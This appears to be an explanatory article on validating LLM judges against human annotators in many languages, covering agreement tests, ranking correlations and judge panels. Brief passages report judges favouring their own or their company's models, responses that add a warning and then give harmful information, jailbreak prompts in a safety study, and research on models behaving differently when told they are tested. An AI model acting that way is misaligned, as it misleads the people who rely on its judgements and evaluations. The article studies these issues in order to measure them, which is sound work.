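One suggestion is to give more weight to outputs with rarer labels, so that each label counts equally in total. Weighting a sample of 84 coherent and 16 incoherent dialogues this way makes it only as informative as about 54 equally weighted dialogues.

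Passing the alt-test also doesn't show that a judge can rank models, since most of its errors may favour the same one.

### When different people label different outputs

The alt-test requires the same annotators to label all or most of the sample, which can be a lot to ask of volunteers in a small language community. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version without this requirement. Each output still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone. For example, 15 speakers could each label 20 dialogues, giving 100 dialogues three labels each.

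The AltRA-Test measures how much agreement drops when the judge replaces one of the humans.

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among these labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does.
3. Replace one label per output with the judge's and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat hundreds of times. The judge passes if the loss stays below the margin in at least 95% of the draws.

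The default margin with three labels per output is 0.1 × (1 − human agreement). For the Estonian coherence labels, it would be 0.1 × (1 − 0.385) = 0.06.

A judge that labelled dialogues at random would clearly fail. It would be in two of the three pairs on every panel, so agreement would fall to about a third, from 0.385 to 0.13. A judge that labelled every dialogue "coherent" would also fail, lowering agreement to about 0.15, because alpha accounts for how often each label occurs. For labels this unbalanced, the AltRA-Test is a better choice than the unweighted alt-test.

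Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance in their test when annotators disagree a lot, but the AltRA-Test's margin grows with disagreement. When human agreement is close to zero, even a useless judge can lower it only slightly. In simulations, random judges began to pass the AltRA-Test when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

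They also ran simulations to check how many outputs the test needs. With 100 outputs, it accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators, and with 200 it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. These simulations had four possible labels and six annotators per output. The test needs more outputs when labels are yes/no or there are fewer annotators, so 100 is probably too few for a sample like the Estonian one.

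On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The researchers could check the test's decisions on one image dataset because it had known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

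A judge that passes when compared with the whole pool of annotators may still disagree with some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups of annotators. A team whose users speak different dialects may want to test the judge against each group separately, with enough labels from each.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge and the annotators share.

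### Choosing annotators and outputs

Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts where possible and reporting who the annotators were, how they were trained, and how well they agreed. If only one expert is available, a team can recruit less experienced speakers and test whether the judge matches the expert's labels more closely than they do, though weak recruits make the judge look better than it is.

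Low agreement between annotators can mean that the instructions are unclear, that some annotators are unsuited to the task, or that the question is a matter of taste. The annotators should discuss the outputs they disagreed on, and the team can then revise the instructions and measure agreement again on new outputs. For the Estonian dialogues, the team would need to state in the revised instructions whether a formal tone counts as a fault when the company has asked for one.

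Low agreement between annotators doesn't limit how accurate a judge can be. Suppose three annotators each label 80% of dialogues correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of yes/no labels, but the majority of the three will be right on about 90%. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority much more often than the annotators match each other.

Chung and Freienthal write that their annotators' agreement "bounds expectations" for how consistent automatic evaluation can be across languages. But a judge's ranking depends on averages, which can be stable even when many individual labels are uncertain.

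A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between collecting more judgements per output and judging more outputs. The Estonian annotators made 300 coherence judgements on 100 dialogues. Judging 300 dialogues once each would have covered 50 dialogues per model and cut the standard error of a difference between two models from 0.13 to 0.07, but it would not have shown how well the annotators agreed.

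A sensible compromise is to have three people label part of the sample and one person label each remaining output. Each annotator should see an equal share of every model's outputs, so that a strict annotator doesn't lower one model's score more than another's. Hiding the model names and the judge's verdicts keeps them from influencing the labels.

### Safety labels in ten languages

AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly compared a judge with human annotators on a larger scale. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced the project, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

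The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards (jailbreaking). A third model and human annotators both judged whether each response was acceptable. The judge model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages.

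| Language | Responses on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |

The other four were English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. The amount of training data doesn't explain this order, since there is far more for Japanese and French than for Kiswahili.

These disagreement rates look low partly because most of the responses were acceptable. Averaged across languages, annotators accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's. A judge that accepted everything would therefore have disagreed with them on about 21% of responses, only slightly more than the real judge did in Japanese.

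The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The response explained what the test required and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge treated this as an adequate warning, but the annotator thought the detailed answer encouraged the test.

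Some of the differences between languages may come from the annotators rather than the judge. Different institutes labelled different languages, most with few annotators and little cross-checking, so the Japanese annotators may have been stricter than the Korean ones. Annotators also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for borderline cases, more diverse annotators, and blind labelling.

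The rules also need a label for responses that don't fit the question. Some Telugu responses switched into English or made no sense, and the participants added a "not applicable" label during the exercise. If annotators can choose only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", they have to guess how to label such responses, and they may guess differently.

The instructions for an expert sample should state which country's law and customs apply, because knowing the language isn't always enough. Although the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, the annotators applied the laws and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

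## People and an LLM judge rank twelve models in Estonian

In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) compared how people and an LLM judge ranked models on answering open-ended questions in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal, who studied a different task, did not compare their Estonian annotators' ranking of the models with the judge's.

The comparison used 57 questions. Forty-seven are translations from MT-Bench, an English question set, and cover writing, reasoning, mathematics, science and the humanities. The other ten are about Estonia. Volunteers saw a question with answers from two anonymous models, then chose the better answer or called them equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the LLM judge, did the same. A win earned a model one point and a tie half a point. A model's win score is its points divided by the number of comparisons it appeared in.

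### The two rankings

| Model | People's score | Judge's score | Place (people → judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.754 | 0.759 | 1 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.746 | 0.772 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.699 | 0.770 | 3 → 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.642 | 0.654 | 4 → 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.552 | 0.473 | 5 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.677 | 6 → 4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.533 | 0.620 | 7 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.500 | 0.428 | 8 → 8 |
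| Qwen2 72B | 0.442 | 0.403 | 9 → 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.389 | 0.205 | 10 → 12 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.327 | 0.226 | 11 → 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.211 | 0.214 | 12 → 11 |

Twelve models make 66 pairs, and the judge orders seven of them differently from people, so Kendall's τ is (59 − 7) / 66 = 0.79. About one random ordering in 19,000 would have seven or fewer reversed pairs. This τ is easily significant in the two-sided test, whereas a τ of 0.73 with six models narrowly misses significance.

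Lillepalu and Alumäe report a Spearman correlation of 0.92 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94, but not τ. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores themselves come to lying on a straight line, so it also takes the size of the gaps between them into account. Both figures match a calculation that includes a thirteenth model, Llammas, which appears in the master's thesis behind the paper, Lillepalu (2025), *Võrdlusanalüüs suurte keelemudelite jõudluse hindamiseks eesti keeles*. Without Llammas, Pearson's correlation is 0.93. Including Llammas lowers τ to 0.77.

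Four models (Claude, Llama 70B, GPT-4o and Llama 8B) move two places between the people's ranking and the judge's, although the paper also states that rankings varied by no more than one position across evaluation methods and scoring schemes. In the thesis, Lillepalu correctly makes the one-place claim about the difference between two ways of scoring the judge's verdicts: the win score and Elo, a rating system from chess that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.

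### Where the judge differed from people

Claude was both the judge and one of the models ranked. It ranked itself third, while people ranked it first, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers. But the difference in rank means little, because the judge's top three scores are within 0.013 of each other. People preferred Claude to DeepSeek by only 0.008, and Elo ratings from the human judgements put DeepSeek first.

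This reassurance doesn't extend to other Claude models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges re-judged 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 0.10 and 0.07 higher than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.10 lower.

In the Estonian study, the judge's larger disagreements with people were over other companies' models. It scored GPT-4o 0.13 higher than people did and GPT-4o Mini 0.09 higher. It scored all three Llama models 0.07 to 0.18 lower. In five of the seven inversions, the judge raised a GPT model, lowered a Llama model, or did both.

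The judge may have been right about GPT-4o. Lillepalu compared the volunteers' ranking with the Tehisaru baromeeter ("AI barometer"), a site led by the University of Tartu where visitors ask their own questions in Estonian and vote on the answers. In May 2025, GPT-4o ranked first on the site among the models in the study, while Lillepalu's volunteers ranked it sixth.

Eight of the thesis's models appear on the site in the same version. The volunteers and the site's visitors ranked 7 of the 28 pairs of these models in opposite orders, which gives a τ of 0.50. The judge and the volunteers disagreed on 6 pairs, for a τ of 0.57, so the judge agreed with the volunteers about as well as the site's visitors did. Some of the disagreement between the two groups of people probably comes from the different questions, but it shows that even a good judge may not match one particular group perfectly.

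### The missing number of votes

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports the number of volunteers, the number of votes they cast, or any confidence interval, so it is unclear which of the seven inversions are real disagreements.

If each model had appeared in 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two mid-table models would be about ±0.14. No two adjacent models in the people's ranking are that far apart. Separating Llama 70B from GPT-4o Mini, which are 0.02 apart, would take roughly 10,000 comparisons per model. Even then, the result would rest on only 57 questions, and a different set of questions could favour different models.

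The paper's claim that the judge's agreement is "comparable to human raters" also lacks direct support. Lillepalu and Alumäe do not report how often the judge matched people on single comparisons or how often people matched each other.

*EstLLM* (2026), which presents models adapted to Estonian, also ranks models by Estonian users' votes, but it handles uncertain places better by using bootstrapped confidence intervals to set the ranks, so several models can share a place. An Estonian version of Llama with 8 billion parameters shared first place among the open models with several much larger ones. A team checking a judge could likewise leave out pairs of models that the human votes don't separate and calculate τ on the rest.

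### How weak models raise the agreement

People's scores range from 0.21 to 0.75, so many of the 66 pairs are easy. Leaving out the weakest models changes τ considerably, although the judge's verdicts stay the same:

| Models kept, by people's score | Inversions | Pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 7 | 66 | 0.79 |
| Top 9 | 5 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Top 7 | 5 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Top 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.60 |
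| Top 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

The three weakest models account for 30 pairs but only two inversions, so removing them raises the share of pairs that are inverted. Agreement doesn't fall steadily as models are removed, because with so few pairs a single inversion has a large effect.

Six of the seven inversions are among the 16 pairs of models whose human scores differ by less than 0.1, so τ for those pairs alone is (10 − 6) / 16 = 0.25. The other 50 pairs contain one inversion, for a τ of 0.96. The judge can reliably tell a strong model from a weak one, but a developer choosing among the best few would learn little from its ranking.

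Uncertainty in the human scores may explain some of the low agreement on close pairs. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' rankings of 18 models with Chatbot Arena's. It largely avoided this problem by using only pairs whose human ratings had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge among pairs with similar ratings. With GPT-4o as judge, it dropped by 25 points for pairs about 40 rating points apart, a gap at which people would be expected to prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

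When models differ widely in quality, other measures can also correlate well with people's rankings. Lillepalu and Alumäe tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Estonian national exams. The exam results had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the people's ranking, not far below the judge's 0.92, even though multiple-choice questions don't test how well a model writes. A judge's correlation is more informative when reported alongside a simple baseline like this one.

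The Estonian result is also for a single judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the five judges' rankings of nine leading models from 2025 had τ values from 0.17 to 0.89 with the human ranking, with a median of 0.67. Switching from English to other languages made much less difference than switching judges:

| Judge | τ in English | τ in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
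| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The last column pools many languages, so it could hide a failure in one of them. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may have lowered its agreement. Still, the two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, so knowing that a judge is generally capable is a poor substitute for checking it against people.

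### Why the result looks better than the coherence rankings

Chung and Freienthal's published correlations for coherence are close to zero or negative, but their own averages give much higher correlations. They also compared a judge's rankings across languages, while Lillepalu and Alumäe compared a judge's rankings with people's in one language. The Estonian result therefore doesn't contradict theirs. Three features of Lillepalu and Alumäe's test made high agreement easier to reach.

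The judge chose between answers instead of scoring them separately. Two good dialogues can both receive the maximum coherence score of 3, but a judge comparing them can still prefer one. The best model's win score was 0.77, so there was no ceiling effect.

Gao and colleagues found that pairwise comparison helped weaker judges most. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B's τ with the human ranking was 0.48 when they averaged its direct scores and 0.82 when it compared pairs. GPT-4o did slightly better with direct scores, at 0.87 against 0.80. The weaker judges gave many nearly identical scores, so their averages barely separated the models.

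A team that already has direct scores can sometimes recover the lost differences without running the judge again. For each prompt, it counts the model with the higher score as the winner, then ranks the models by their wins. On another set of questions, this raised Llama's τ from 0.40 to 0.73. The models must all have answered the same prompts.

The Estonian models' scores were also further apart. Their win scores covered more than half of the possible range, while Chung and Freienthal's three best models were nearly equal in coherence.

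Finally, the task relied less on a detailed knowledge of Estonian. A judge can often recognise a wrong answer to a translated maths question even if it misses awkward phrasing. According to the instructions in Lillepalu's thesis, Claude might also receive an approximate correct answer. By contrast, checking whether a support dialogue makes sense requires following several messages and noticing contradictions between them. The paper doesn't give separate results for the ten questions about Estonia, which would have tested local knowledge better.

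### How ties change the figure in three other languages

The Estonian win scores can't show how often the judge and people chose the same answer. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. SeaBench has 100 open-ended questions per language, each with a follow-up. Native linguists wrote them to reflect local life instead of translating them from English.

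GPT-4o scored answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, using a reference answer. One linguist per language compared pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, giving 600 votes per language. Liu and colleagues treated GPT-4o scores that differed by one point or less as a tie, so that they could compare its scores with the linguists' votes.

GPT-4o matched the linguists on 64.9% of comparisons when ties counted as a possible verdict, and on 91.3% of those that neither side called a tie. The higher figure covers only about 245 of the 600 votes per language.

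The published percentages and counts allow a rough reconstruction of all 1,799 comparisons. The last column shows what happens if only equal scores count as ties:

| Verdicts | One point or less is a tie | Only equal scores are a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 675 | 831 |
| Both call a tie | 492 | 270 |
| Only one calls a tie | 571 | 572 |
| Opposite winners | 61 | 126 |
| **Agreement with ties** | **64.9%** | **61.2%** |
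| **Agreement without ties** | **91.3%** | **86.4%** |

GPT-4o and the linguists chose opposite winners in only 3% of comparisons under the original rule. In most of their disagreements, one side picked a winner and the other judged neither answer better. These disagreements matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is noticeably better than the old one.

Excluding ties can also make a judge look reliable when it rarely picks a winner. Claude 3 Haiku agreed with the linguists on only 50.6% of comparisons when ties were included, but on 88.5% when they were excluded, less than three points behind GPT-4o. The higher figure is based on about 155 votes per language, because Haiku gave many pairs of answers similar scores. A team should therefore report both percentages and the number of comparisons used for each.

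The spread of model quality may have affected these figures too. GPT-4o's agreement without ties was highest in Thai, at 95.8%, against 91.3% in Indonesian and 86.7% in Vietnamese. The models' average scores also varied most in Thai, from 2.25 to 7.37. In the other two languages, the gap between the best and worst model was about 3.6 points. But each language had a different linguist, and no second person labelled the same answers, so differences between the linguists could also explain the result.

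## Agreement on rankings and on single answers in Indian languages

A larger study, in India, compared an LLM judge with human raters on model rankings and on single answers, using the same models and raters for both.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages, with 12 to 20 per language. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada question asks why film actors become prominent politicians in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. Workers from Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, judged the answers on their phones, with three people per item, and GPT-4 judged the same items.

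The study used pairwise comparison, with ties allowed, and direct scoring. In direct scoring, people and the judge scored each answer out of 5, with up to two points for its language, up to two for how well it did the task, and one if it contained no hallucinations (made-up facts).

| | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's and people's rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.76 | 0.65 |
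| Judge and people on single items (κ) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| People with each other on single items (κ) | 0.54 | 0.49 |

τ and κ are different scales, so the rows for rankings and single items are easier to compare as percentages. In pairwise comparison, the judge put about 88% of model pairs in the same order as people did, but it matched people on only 69% of single comparisons. In direct scoring, the figures were about 83% and 61%.

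In direct scoring, the judge also agreed with people less on the cultural questions (κ = 0.24) than on health and finance (κ = 0.37). People agreed with each other almost equally well on both, at 0.47 and 0.49, so the cultural questions were harder for the judge than for them.

### Ten languages

| Language | Models | τ, pairwise comparison | τ, direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 15 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
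| Gujarati | 13 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Kannada | 14 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Malayalam | 14 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Marathi | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Odia | 14 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Punjabi | 13 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | 14 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 15 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Watts and colleagues name Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi as languages in which the judge agreed very little with people on single comparisons. Yet the judge's Marathi ranking had a τ of 0.82 with the human ranking, among the highest of the ten languages.

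The format mattered as well as the language. Telugu had one of the lower values for pairwise comparison and the highest for direct scoring. A developer who checks the judge in one format therefore can't assume the result will hold in the other.

### Perfect scores for imperfect answers

The Hindi results for direct scoring show what the judge missed. These are eight of the 20 models:

| Model | People's score | Judge's score | Place (people → judge) |
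|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.95 | 5.00 | 1 → joint 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.85 | 5.00 | 2 → joint 1 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 3 → joint 1 |
| AryaBhatta-Llama3GenZ | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4 → joint 1 |
| Aya 23 35B | 4.15 | 5.00 | 9 → joint 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.95 | 10 → 7 |
| Llamavaad | 2.25 | 4.75 | 16 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 1.05 | 20 → 20 |

The judge gave five models a perfect average, including Aya, which people ranked ninth. It found no hallucinations in Aya's or Llamavaad's answers, but people found them in 8 of Aya's 20 answers and all 20 of Llamavaad's.

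Aya's case is a less serious ranking error than it looks. When people compared Hindi answers side by side, they ranked Aya second. People's two Hindi rankings of all 20 models, one from comparisons and one from scores, have a τ of only 0.62, which is lower than the judge's τ with people in either format. People placed GPT-3.5 Turbo fifth by score but 17th by comparison, so even a human ranking depends a good deal on the evaluation format.

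As in the Estonian study, including weak models makes the judge's ranking look better. τ calculated from the published ranks falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when only the ten models that people scored highest are compared.

Other languages had more extreme cases. In Bengali, the judge gave perfect averages to five models that people had scored from 2.05 to 4.35. In Odia, people gave every GPT-3.5 Turbo answer zero, while the judge gave the same answers an average of 4.60. A team using this judge to filter out bad Odia answers would have let most of them through.

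In pairwise comparison, the judge can't give perfect scores, but it still misses errors. When people had found hallucinations in both answers, the judge picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

GPT-4 also ranked itself 1.4 places higher than people did, on average across languages. Watts and colleagues attribute this to self-preference. But GPT-4 also ranked Google's Gemma 7B 1.3 places higher than people did, so self-preference may not fully explain the result.

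### Three kinds of agreement

GPT-4 is an old model, and a single judge can't show whether other judges share its errors. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, went back to the directly scored answers with five judges: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They kept 1,182 answers in eight languages, leaving out Gujarati and Punjabi, and calculated three average correlations:

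- between two judges
- between a judge and a person
- between two people

Each is a Pearson correlation over single answers.

| What they scored | Judge–judge | Judge–person | Person–person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

When scoring language, two LLM judges agree with each other as well as two people do, but a judge agrees with a person much less. Part of the agreement between judges must therefore come from something people don't share, such as overlooking the same unnatural phrases, so it doesn't by itself show that the judges' scores are good.

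Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher figure for task quality to its being the only criterion with a verifiable answer, and they call the other two subjective. The pattern held separately for health, finance and everyday life. But these labels are debatable. Whether an answer contains a made-up fact is also verifiable, and the Karya workers searched the web to check. Task quality includes whether an answer is complete, which is partly a matter of opinion. With only one criterion in the "verifiable" group, other differences could explain the result just as well. For example, a judge can often assess whether an answer addresses the question without verifying every fact in it.

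As with the Estonian labels, a judge can agree with a person more closely than two people agree with each other. If people's random errors are independent, a judge that always gave the average score of a very large group would correlate with a single person at √0.357 = 0.60 on language. A judge that reached 100% in the last column would therefore be only as good as one more annotator.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out rater

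On task quality, the judges agree with a single person less than two people agree with each other, with an average correlation of 0.418 compared with 0.474. The judges' average correlation rises to 0.519 when they are compared with the average of all three people, because averaging cancels out some individual errors. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would overstate how well the judges do relative to people, because the two figures use different references.

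Watts and colleagues made an unequal comparison of this kind. They measured GPT-4's agreement with the three workers' combined verdict, but measured the workers' agreement with each other. The gap in pairwise comparison between GPT-4's κ of 0.49 and the workers' 0.54 therefore probably understates how far GPT-4 is below the human level.

Mukherjee and colleagues make the comparison fair by holding out each rater in turn, as the alternative annotator test does. They correlate that rater's scores, and each judge's, with the average of the other two raters' scores, then average the correlations over the three rounds.

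They report the results as angles. Suppose a person scores three answers 2, 1 and 0, and a judge scores them 2, 0 and 1. Both average 1, and subtracting the average leaves the vectors (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, so the angle is 60°. The Pearson correlation of the two sets of scores is also 0.5, because it follows the same formula. In general,

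cos θ = |r|,

so an angle of 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. The share of the variation in one set of scores that the other leaves unexplained is 1 − r², or 75% in this example. For a single criterion, the angle contains no information that the correlation lacks. It even loses the sign, since a judge that scored everything backwards would also have an angle of 0°.

| What they scored | Average judge | Held-out person |
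|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.25 (75.4°) | 0.43 (64.4°) |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 (73.1°) | 0.44 (63.8°) |
| Task quality | 0.49 (60.7°) | 0.55 (56.4°) |

The best single judge did slightly better than the held-out person on task quality, at 55.3°. No judge matched the held-out person on the other two criteria.

### Why more judges don't close the gap

Averaging several judges removes errors that differ from judge to judge but leaves the ones they share. If r₁ is one judge's correlation with the human reference and j is the correlation between two judges, the average of k similar judges has a correlation of about

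rₖ = r₁ / √((1 + (k − 1) × j) / k).

For hallucinations, r₁ is 0.29 and j is 0.35. The correlation for five judges together is 0.29 / √(2.4 / 5) = 0.42, close to the value Mukherjee and colleagues measured. As the number of judges, k, grows, the correlation approaches a limit of 0.29 / √0.35 = 0.49.

On task quality, the average of two judges did better than the held-out person. On hallucinations, about nine judges should be enough to do so, because the limit of 0.49 is above the held-out person's 0.44. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges would be enough on hallucinations or language. Their limit for hallucinations is lower because they assume that each added judge helps about 0.6 times as much as the one before, but the gains from averaging shrink more slowly than that. For language, the formula gives a limit of 0.42, just below the held-out person's 0.43.

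But a large panel of judges against one person is a generous comparison, since averaging helps people too. The same reasoning can estimate how well an unlimited panel of judges would match an unlimited panel of people, assuming that the individual errors on each side are independent:

| What they scored | One person | Unlimited judges | People needed to match unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
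| Hallucinations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Task quality | 0.69 | 0.83 | 2.5 |

The two middle columns are estimated correlations with the unlimited human panel. On language and hallucinations, two annotators would follow the human consensus more closely than any number of LLM judges like these five. On task quality, it would take about three annotators to match a large panel of LLM judges, so using such a panel could save annotators a meaningful amount of work.

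A plain average might also waste information if some judges are better than others. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore chose the weights for the five judges that best predicted people's average scores, and tested the predictions on answers not used to choose the weights. The predictions explained 45% of the variation in task quality but only about 20% for each of the other two criteria. Because the raters made mistakes, even a perfect judge could explain only about 73% and 63%, respectively.

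### Two protocols side by side

Mukherjee and colleagues turned their method into a four-step protocol. The first three steps differ from Chung and Freienthal's more than the similar purpose would suggest:

| Step | Chung and Freienthal | Mukherjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check with automatic metrics that the texts are comparable | Compare the judges' scores with people's and with chance, and report all three kinds of agreement |
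| 2 | Have experts label about 100 outputs | With at least three raters, hold one out and compare each judge with that person |
| 3 | Test whether the judge ranks the models as the experts do | Use a panel of judges only if what the judges share also matches people |

The fourth step in both is to try to repair a judge that fails.

The second protocol assumes that human labels already exist, so a team without labels would still need Chung and Freienthal's second step. It also doesn't measure how the judge ranks models. GPT-4's τ of 0.65 to 0.76 with the Karya workers suggests that it could do reasonably well on Chung and Freienthal's third step. It could still fail the held-out comparison on language and hallucinations, which would matter mainly to a team that wants to filter single answers.

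The first step compares each judge with chance by shuffling the human scores among the answers and recalculating the angle. Over 500 shuffles, the average angle was about 88.7°. Every judge did better than every shuffle on all three criteria, so even the weakest judge's scores had some real relation to the human scores. But a judge can pass this test easily and still be far behind a person.

The first step also measures how much of the scale the judges use and how many independent distinctions their scores make. On a second set of answers about community health, the number of distinctions was almost unrelated to how closely the 40 tested judges agreed with people, so a team with little time could skip counting distinctions.

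Sample size is a bigger obstacle. With 100 answers, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a team could easily miss even the largest gap here, between 0.25 and 0.43. When Mukherjee and colleagues split the 405 community health answers into random halves, there was little agreement between the halves on which judges beat chance.

### What is missing from the reanalysis

The number of answers per language ranged from 300 in Hindi to 60 in Odia. In all eight languages, judges agreed with each other more than with people, but the difference was 0.227 in Bengali and only 0.005 in Telugu. In the original study, GPT-4's ranking from direct scores also matched people's ranking worst in Bengali and best in Telugu. Both results use the same human ratings, so they are not fully independent evidence. Each language also had its own questions and workers, so the variation between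 languages may not come from the languages themselves.

The reanalysis also kept only answers that all three people had rated in full, which was about half the answers in the eight languages. In Odia it kept 60 of 280. The Karya workers could mark an answer as gibberish instead of rating it, so many of the missing answers may have been the worst ones, which are easy to rate. Leaving out easy cases tends to lower correlations for people as well as judges.

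It left out pairwise comparisons, the format in which GPT-4 had agreed with people best. In the data that Mukherjee and colleagues received, GPT-4's verdicts had a negative κ with all three people, about −0.19, while the people agreed with each other at about 0.54. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the file had answers A and B swapped for the judge. Anyone who reuses the data should check this first, because a labelling error could make the judge look terrible.

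Mukherjee and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5.5, on the community health answers. The average judge's correlation with people was 0.09, half the average correlation between judges, and GPT-5.5's was 0.12. The data didn't show who had given each human label, so they couldn't measure how well people agreed with each other. The judges may have done badly, or the human scores may have been too noisy for any judge to match.

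### Newer judges, late 2026

On simpler tasks, recent judges can agree closely with people. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. They used Gemma 4 31B to label whether responses refused a request. GPT-6 Luna labelled some of the same responses, and one native speaker per language reviewed 320 of Gemma's labels.

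| Language | κ with GPT-6 Luna | κ with the native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Kannada | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Telugu | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The agreement between the two judges did not reveal a problem in Telugu. The native speaker rejected 68 of Gemma's Telugu labels, and in every case Gemma had labeled as a refusal a response that the speaker considered compliant. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68. Without those prompts, the speaker would have rejected about 9% of the labels, not far above the 4% to 7% in the other languages.

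With only one reviewer, it isn't clear whether the judge or the reviewer misread the four prompts. The reviewers also saw Gemma's label before deciding, which probably raised agreement in every language. Still, Telugu had the smallest gap between judges and people in the reanalysis and by far the largest here, so a good result on one task in a language doesn't carry over to another task.

Comparing open-ended answers remains harder. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Hindi and Urdu. People chose the better answer, or a tie, on each of five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's verdicts 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%, mainly because so many comparisons were ties.

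Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", separates the judges from such guessing more clearly. It also offers another test of panels:

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 |
| Majority vote of the best five | 48.9 |
| Majority vote of nine | 46.5 |
| Majority vote of all 12 | 45.7 |
| Always the most common verdict | 28.3 |

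No panel beat the best single judge. Adding weaker judges made the vote worse, which the formula for averaging similar judges doesn't allow for.

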